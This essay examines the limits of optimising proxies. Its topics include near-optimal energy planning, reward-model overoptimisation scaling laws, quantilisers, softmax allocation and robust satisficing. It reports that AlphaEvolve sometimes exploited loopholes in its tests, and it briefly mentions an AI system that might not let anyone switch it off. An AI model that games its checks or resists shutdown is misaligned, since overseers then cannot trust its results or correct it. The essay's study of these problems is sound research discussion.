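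A small margin is often enough to leave a real choice. In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) planned investments for an industrial site in Germany without knowing future energy and carbon prices. They allowed a plan only if, under every set of prices they considered, it cost at most a fixed percentage more than the best plan for those prices. The safest plan never cost more than 2.2% extra, whereas plans that were ideal for one set of prices could cost 30.9% extra under another. At a limit of 3.5%, close to the 2.2% minimum, the range of choice for each technology was already about 60% as wide as at 10%.

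### Candidates that only look different

A long list of candidates can contain very few real alternatives. Chang and colleagues found that one earlier method generated far too many plans, most of them not significantly different from one another. Another searched for plans that differed from the best one but didn't compare them with each other, so they could all be alike. Hop, Skip and Jump avoids this by searching for plans that differ from every earlier one. Planners can also generate many plans by any method and then screen out those that are too similar.

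People who use a search to find candidates first have to decide what counts as a difference between them. The plans in the German study varied widely, but Schricker and colleagues found that much of this variety was surplus capacity, which is equipment beyond what a plan needs that hardly ever runs. Spending the permitted extra money on an idle boiler changes the plan, but it doesn't give the judge a new way to supply the site. Bergup and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for designs with high investment costs, and they left some of the results out of a comparison.

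The opposite mistake is to miss options that really are different. *ORACLE* (2025) compared its own method with existing ones on a model of the Swiss energy system and found that the existing methods left significant parts of the near-optimal design space unexplored. The list a judge sees may omit workable plans, so she should be slow to conclude that something is impossible because no plan on the list includes it.

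### Judges who miss the same things

The second judgement often misses what the first missed, because the same people made both or because both relied on the same information. Several people in the Bochum study said a reliable energy supply was important to them. The model didn't cover technical reliability, so the ranking couldn't reflect it either. A design that was cheap because it was prone to failure would have passed both tests.

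A shortlist makes shared mistakes more likely to matter, because the search has selected for them. In the example with 100 options, error accounts for half the average score of the top ten, so their scores are about 1.2 too high on average. If the judge's errors are independent of those in the score, she doesn't overrate these ten on average. If her errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those in the score, she overrates them by about 0.6 on average. She may still choose sensibly among the ten, but she is too likely to decide that the winner is good enough to go ahead with. An employer has this problem when they shortlist applicants by how well they write about themselves and then judge them on how well they talk about themselves.

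The judge can also lose her independence by seeing the ranking. Donahue and colleagues model this as *anchoring*, in which the order of the algorithm's list pulls the person's own ranking towards it, and find that the pair then always do worse than the algorithm alone. In the example with three options, if the person takes the algorithm's order as correct and then makes her own errors, she adds no information of her own, and the chance of ending up with the best option falls from 57% to 48%.

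A manager who routinely approves the top entry neither adds errors nor catches any. In the example with 100 options, she gets 1.77, the same as with no second judgement, but she may feel safer because someone has reviewed the choice.

The simplest protection is to shuffle the list and have the judge form her own view before she sees the scores. The tool in Longyearbyen started each resident at a random design instead of the cheapest, although it marked the cheapest setting on every slider. Once the judge has her own view, she should combine it with the scores, since they still contain information she lacks.

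### When a proof does the judging

In mathematics the second judgement can be almost beyond dispute. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49.

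It does no harm if most of the language models' proposals are useless, because anyone can check the final recipe. They multiply out the 48 products and see whether these combine to give the 16 numbers in the answer. If they do, the recipe works for every pair of grids, however it was found. Alice can reject the parachute, but she has no similar test to prove that a travel plan contains nothing she would mind.

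Even in mathematics, the test has to be strict. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the tests instead of solving the problem. For example, if a curve has to stay above zero everywhere but the test checks only certain points, a hard search can find a curve that passes at those points and dips below zero between them. The test has become a proxy because it guided the search. To judge the candidates, a mathematician needs a check that played no part in finding them, such as a proof that covers the whole curve.

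## How far should optimisation go when neither extreme is right?

Few choosers can check their scores for mistakes as reliably as a mathematical proof would. They can still decide how strongly to optimise for the score, and the best amount often lies between ignoring it and picking the highest-scoring option.

### A score that helps and then harms

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) presents a simple example in which a language model can give three answers to a question. Each answer has a quality, the chance that it is acceptable, and a reward, the score the developers train on. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that pleased the people who rated earlier answers.

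| Answer | Original probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Odd | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The odd answer has the lowest quality but the highest reward. The reward still looks like a good guide across the answers the model originally gives, because its correlation with quality there is about 0.88.

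Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller λ (lambda) means more optimisation pressure.

| λ | Chance of the odd answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
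| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality rises and then falls because the gaps in reward differ in size. The good answer's reward is 0.14 higher than the middling one's, while the odd answer's is only 0.02 higher than the good one's. At λ = 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of good to middling answers by 16, but the ratio of odd to good answers by only 1.5. Nearly all the early change is therefore from middling to good. Once the middling answer is nearly gone, more optimisation can only replace good answers with odd ones. Between the peak and the end of the table, the average reward rises by 3% and quality falls by more than half.

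Quality stays above the original model's 0.743 until λ drops to about 0.008. A developer who checked only whether training had improved on the original would therefore approve settings well past the best one.

Gans suggests that developers who must train on a flawed reward keep λ fairly large. Where they can, he suggests they leave the model unchanged and choose among its answers afterwards, which keeps the middling answer available for a user with different needs. The reward is still flawed, though. When the highest-reward answer is chosen from four or five of the original model's answers, quality averages 0.84. With 100 answers it averages 0.47, because a large sample usually includes the odd one.

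### Why a little pressure usually helps

The first step in the table can be worked out without knowing anything about the odd answer in particular. Write μ (mu) for 1/λ, so that a larger μ means more pressure. When μ is very small, training multiplies each probability by about 1 + μ(r − r̄), where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward. The average quality then changes by

μ × Cov(quality, reward),

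where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together under the original probabilities. Here it is 0.0097. At μ = 10 this predicts a quality of 0.84, and the exact figure is 0.82. So a little pressure helps whenever the score and true value go together among ordinary options. The covariance gives no warning of the later fall, because the odd answer is too rare to affect it much.

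Marklund and colleagues use the same idea to prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with a machine that has no information about its designer's wishes or its surroundings, and that picks at random among the policies that look best without that information. The designer can then give it only a limited number of bits of information about what she wants. The theorem states that, however small that number, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure will do better on average than the original machine does.

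The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of true value plus random noise. The noise is unrelated to value, so on average it doesn't affect the covariance between the proxy and true value. That covariance is the same small multiple of the variance in true value among the starting policies, which is positive if the policies differ in value at all.

The theorem assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and a machine that is penalised for moving away from its starting behaviour. It also requires the starting policies to differ in true value at least sometimes, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between. These conditions are mild, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer may have a different one. If her proxy tends to favour the worse options, the covariance is negative and even slight pressure does harm. With very few bits, the multiple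 has to be tiny, and the gain may be too. The theorem also doesn't establish how much pressure is right, although its name suggests that it does.

### Where the peak lies for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in real language models. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true value. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

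They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, training gradually changes the model so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

To measure optimisation pressure, they used the *KL divergence* between the new model and the original. This is the average of log(new probability/original probability), taken over the answers the new model gives. A model that always gives an answer that used to have a probability of 1 in 50 has a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9. For best-of-n sampling it is

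KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted well:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α (alpha) reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β (beta) reflects how quickly its faults take over. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

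The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at 100 answers, where the divergence is 3.6, it would return to its starting level at a divergence of 14.5, or about five million answers. Someone comparing answers by hand might pass the peak without losing all the gains, whereas an automatic search could go much further. On the reinforcement learning curve, the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large at the return to zero as at the peak.

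Larger proxies and more training data both led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy's faults sooner. The larger model gained less because it started from better answers.

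Developers can't carry a safe limit on KL divergence over from one optimisation method to another. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, since a model can change in many ways that don't affect the score.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, so the proxies must have had errors of some other kind. The gold score came from a reward model, so the experiment shows how one reward model fails to match another. Scores from human judges might have peaked at a different amount of optimisation.

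Similar curves have since appeared without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. It uses GPT-4's judgement of which answers are better to stand in for true value. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Such training is known to produce overly long answers, but penalising length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

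### How much data a hard search needs

Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. The chooser has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and may move at most a divergence of K from her starting behaviour. They prove that her average gain is at most

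σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Two limits produce this formula. First, someone who stays close to her starting behaviour can't favour the best answers very strongly, however well she knows them. Second, the data are limited, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. Even if she knew the exact values of all the relevant answers, she could do no better than take the best, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

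Once K passes roughly log(pM), more pressure can't raise the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n sampling, where the divergence is about log n − 1, the number of candidates would then grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The limit rises very slowly with more comparisons, increasing by only about a quarter when they go from 3,000 to 300,000.

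The tests of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it predicted the effect of more data better than assuming linear or square-root growth did.

The formula gives a ceiling, which levels off and never falls. The paper also shows that a well-constructed proxy gets within a constant factor of this ceiling however large K becomes, so a shortage of data alone doesn't force a decline. Whether hard optimisation merely stops helping or does damage depends on what the proxy gets wrong. A developer will rarely know p, so she can use the rule to decide how fast to raise the limit as her data grows, but not where to set it initially.

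### Stopping before the fall

A chooser can watch the optimisation and stop it, instead of setting a limit in advance. In the reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It therefore acted like early stopping, although they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

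In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy. They treat the proxy and the true objective as two directions in a space of possible behaviours. The chooser doesn't know the true direction, only that it lies within some angle θ (theta) of the proxy. The optimiser first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it meets a constraint, it has to turn and move along the constraint, at some angle φ (phi) to the proxy.

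In the worst case, the angle between the chooser's movement and the true objective is φ + θ. Progress towards the true objective continues while this angle is below 90° and reverses above it, so the chooser should stop as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90°.

Their proof covers problems with a finite number of situations and actions, where the constraints form flat surfaces. The same reasoning applies at each step of Neth's example with happiness and beauty. True value counts the two equally and the proxy counts only happiness, so θ is 45°. Someone who starts at (2, 2) can raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, and φ stays at zero. At (4, 2) she reaches the resource limit, where each further unit of happiness would reduce beauty by about four units. Continuing would raise φ to 76°, so she stops with a total of 6. Maximising happiness would have given her a total of 4.25.

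The rule is only as good as her bound on the angle. If she wrongly believed that the true objective was within 10° of the proxy, she would continue until φ reached 80° and end up with 5.67. A bound that is too wide makes her stop too early, because the rule allows for every objective within that angle. If she actually cared very little about beauty, for example, she would have stopped while the outcome was still improving.

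Neth proposes a weaker rule, "chill optimization", that requires no angles. The chooser builds the best proxy she can and starts optimising. She needs only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. When they start to get worse, she stops, tries to build a better proxy, and begins again. Neth acknowledges that this may never reach the best state. It may not even improve on the starting point, since the first steps could already be harmful.

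It can take a lot of evidence to notice that quality has started to fall. Suppose a developer in Gans's example estimates quality by having people judge samples of answers as acceptable or not. She would need about 6,900 judgements at each setting for the fall from 0.862 to 0.850 to equal two standard errors, but only about 190 for the fall from 0.862 to 0.784. The declines that are hardest to detect also do the least harm, so stopping a little late does limited damage when the curve bends as gently as this one.

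The rule suits things people can adjust gradually and reverse, such as a hospital target or a tax rate. It would not have helped Alice, who would have learned only on the way down that the plan was bad. Neth also mentions that officials may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing measure, and that an AI system might not let anyone switch it off.

### Choosing at random from the top tenth

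The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different safeguard in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantiliser* starts from a distribution of options that the chooser trusts, such as the things people ordinarily do in the same situation. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

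Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary options would be a disaster, and the score doesn't reveal which. Even if all of them score in the top tenth, they make up only 1 in 100 of the options there, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of picking one. In general, a quantiliser makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, and the average harm can't rise by more than the same factor.

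The next table gives this cap alongside the average score, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% |

Going from the top tenth to the top thousandth nearly doubles the score but removes the protection. Taylor showed that no other method achieves a higher average score with the same guarantee. This is because each option's probability is capped, so the average is highest when the top scorers get as much probability as the cap allows.

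In Gans's example, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses the odd answer 4% of the time and the good answer otherwise, for an average quality of 0.88, slightly better than the table's peak of 0.862. The quantiliser makes both answers more likely by the same factor, whereas training always favours the odd answer over the good one. The choice of q still matters, because the average quality is only 0.80 with q = 0.1.

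Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. Someone who draws ten ordinary options and takes the top scorer can pick a disaster only if one of the ten is a disaster, and the chance of that is about 1%. Her average score is 1.54, a little below the quantiliser's 1.75 for the same cap. But the method is much easier in practice because she doesn't need to rank the whole distribution.

Both methods depend on disasters being rare in the trusted distribution. If the real rate of disasters among ordinary options is 1 in 50, the cap on the risk of disaster at q = 0.1 is 20%. Bob would be fairly safe picking from the fastest tenth of the journeys that travellers actually make, but not from the fastest tenth of the plans he could think of, since many of those are dangerous.

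The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. If the chance of disaster is really 1% each time, someone who makes 100 independent choices has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 10% if she had always done the ordinary thing. A quantiliser can also hardly ever find something new. A method for multiplying 4 × 4 grids with 48 multiplications is so rare among ordinary computer programs that q would have to be minute, which would make the cap on risk too high to offer any protection.

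### Spreading resources across options

A person deciding where to put money or time can choose several options at once. In *We Can Do Better than Argmax* (2022), Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech criticise a model they find common in effective altruism, in which everything goes to the option with the highest estimate. Computer scientists call this *argmax*. They observe that sensible people already depart from it in improvised ways, and they suggest *softmax* as a more principled alternative. An option with estimated value v receives a share proportional to

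e^(v/T),

where T, the temperature, sets how evenly the resources spread. This is Gans's training formula again, with every option equally likely to begin with and T in place of λ.

If three projects have estimated values of 10, 9 and 5, setting T = 2 gives them 59%, 36% and 5% of the money. Kulveit and Leech argue that something like this is better when a whole community is dividing its efforts, when some opportunities are short-lived or not yet known, and when a funder is large enough to use up the best opportunity. If everyone backs the top project, nobody learns whether the second was better, and the last pounds given to the first may achieve very little.

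They concede that taking the top option does less badly when values are heavy-tailed. If the estimates were 100, 9 and 5, backing only the first project would lose little value even if the other two deserved some money. Softmax at T = 2 would also give virtually all the money to the first.

One objection is that a good optimiser would spread resources in these situations without being told to, because she would choose a way of deciding that allowed for exploration and diminishing returns. If each project's benefit is its estimated value multiplied by the logarithm of the money it receives, the best split is proportional to the values, which gives 42%, 38% and 21%. This calculation uses no temperature, because the shares follow from how quickly the returns diminish.

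The objection is right in theory, and softmax itself solves an optimisation problem: it maximises the average estimate minus T times the KL divergence from equal shares. But a funder who can't say how quickly returns diminish can't do the better calculation, and a rough rule for spreading money may then beat backing one project.

The rule's weak point is the temperature. If someone doubles all three estimates by switching to a different unit and leaves T at 2, the shares become 73%, 27% and less than 1%, even though the projects haven't changed. Softmax also works poorly for a single choice that can't be split. Someone who picks one of the three projects at random with these probabilities gets 9.4 on average instead of 10, and has no later choice in which to use what she learns.

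### Making sure of good enough

Someone with little confidence in their estimates could instead look for the option that would still be acceptable if those estimates were badly wrong. This approach, called *robust satisficing*, comes from the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap* theory. In *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2011), Barry Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso defend it as a standard of rational choice when nobody can give meaningful probabilities.

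The chooser first sets a threshold for an acceptable outcome. For each option, she then works out how large the errors in her estimates could be before the outcome might fall below the threshold, and she chooses the option that tolerates the largest errors.

Suppose Alice has to arrive within 110 minutes, and Bob estimates 90 minutes for the taxi and 100 for the train. Traffic is less predictable than the railway, so suppose each unit of error could add 20 minutes to the taxi and 5 to the train. The taxi can tolerate (110 − 90)/20 = 1 unit before Alice is late, and the train can tolerate (110 − 100)/5 = 2. Robust satisficing therefore favours the train, even though the taxi's estimated time is shorter. If she has only 95 minutes, the train is too slow even if Bob's estimate is right, so he should risk the taxi. The choice switches at a deadline of about 103 minutes.

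This differs from Simon's satisficing, in which Bob would take the first acceptable option he found. The objection Slote's critics made also doesn't apply, because Bob has a reason to prefer the slower train.

One criticism is that Bob is still optimising, but for robustness instead of speed. If the errors in the journey times are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20 minutes for the taxi and 5 for the train, the taxi has an 84% chance of arriving within 110 minutes and the train a 98% chance. An ordinary decision theorist who cared only about the deadline would also choose the train. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing is plausible only because people quietly rely on probabilities like these. They also ask what justifies stopping at good enough when an optimising rule could account for robustness.

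The example gives some support to their first worry. Bob had to judge that the taxi's time was four times as uncertain as the train's, which is very close to a judgement about probability. Without that judgement, he would have treated a ten-minute error as equally serious for both, and the taxi would have been the more robust choice whatever the deadline. Like shrinkage, robust satisficing changes the ranking only when some estimates are less reliable than others.

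The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long made a more technical criticism, that info-gap theory is a version of *maximin*, the much older rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. He also objects that it measures robustness outwards from the chooser's best estimate, even though it is meant for situations where that estimate may be far from the truth. Knowing that the train can tolerate two units of error doesn't help much if the real error could be 20. Ben-Haim disputes that his method is maximin, since it doesn't require anyone to say how bad the worst case could be, but this answers the first objection better than the second.

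Robust satisficing also protects only against errors in the estimates, but Bob's original problem was the objective. A helicopter from the nearest open ground would take under 55 minutes and avoid the traffic, so it could probably tolerate larger errors than the train and still get Alice there on time. If the deadline is the only requirement, the helicopter is the robust choice, even though it would have to land on a stranger's field.
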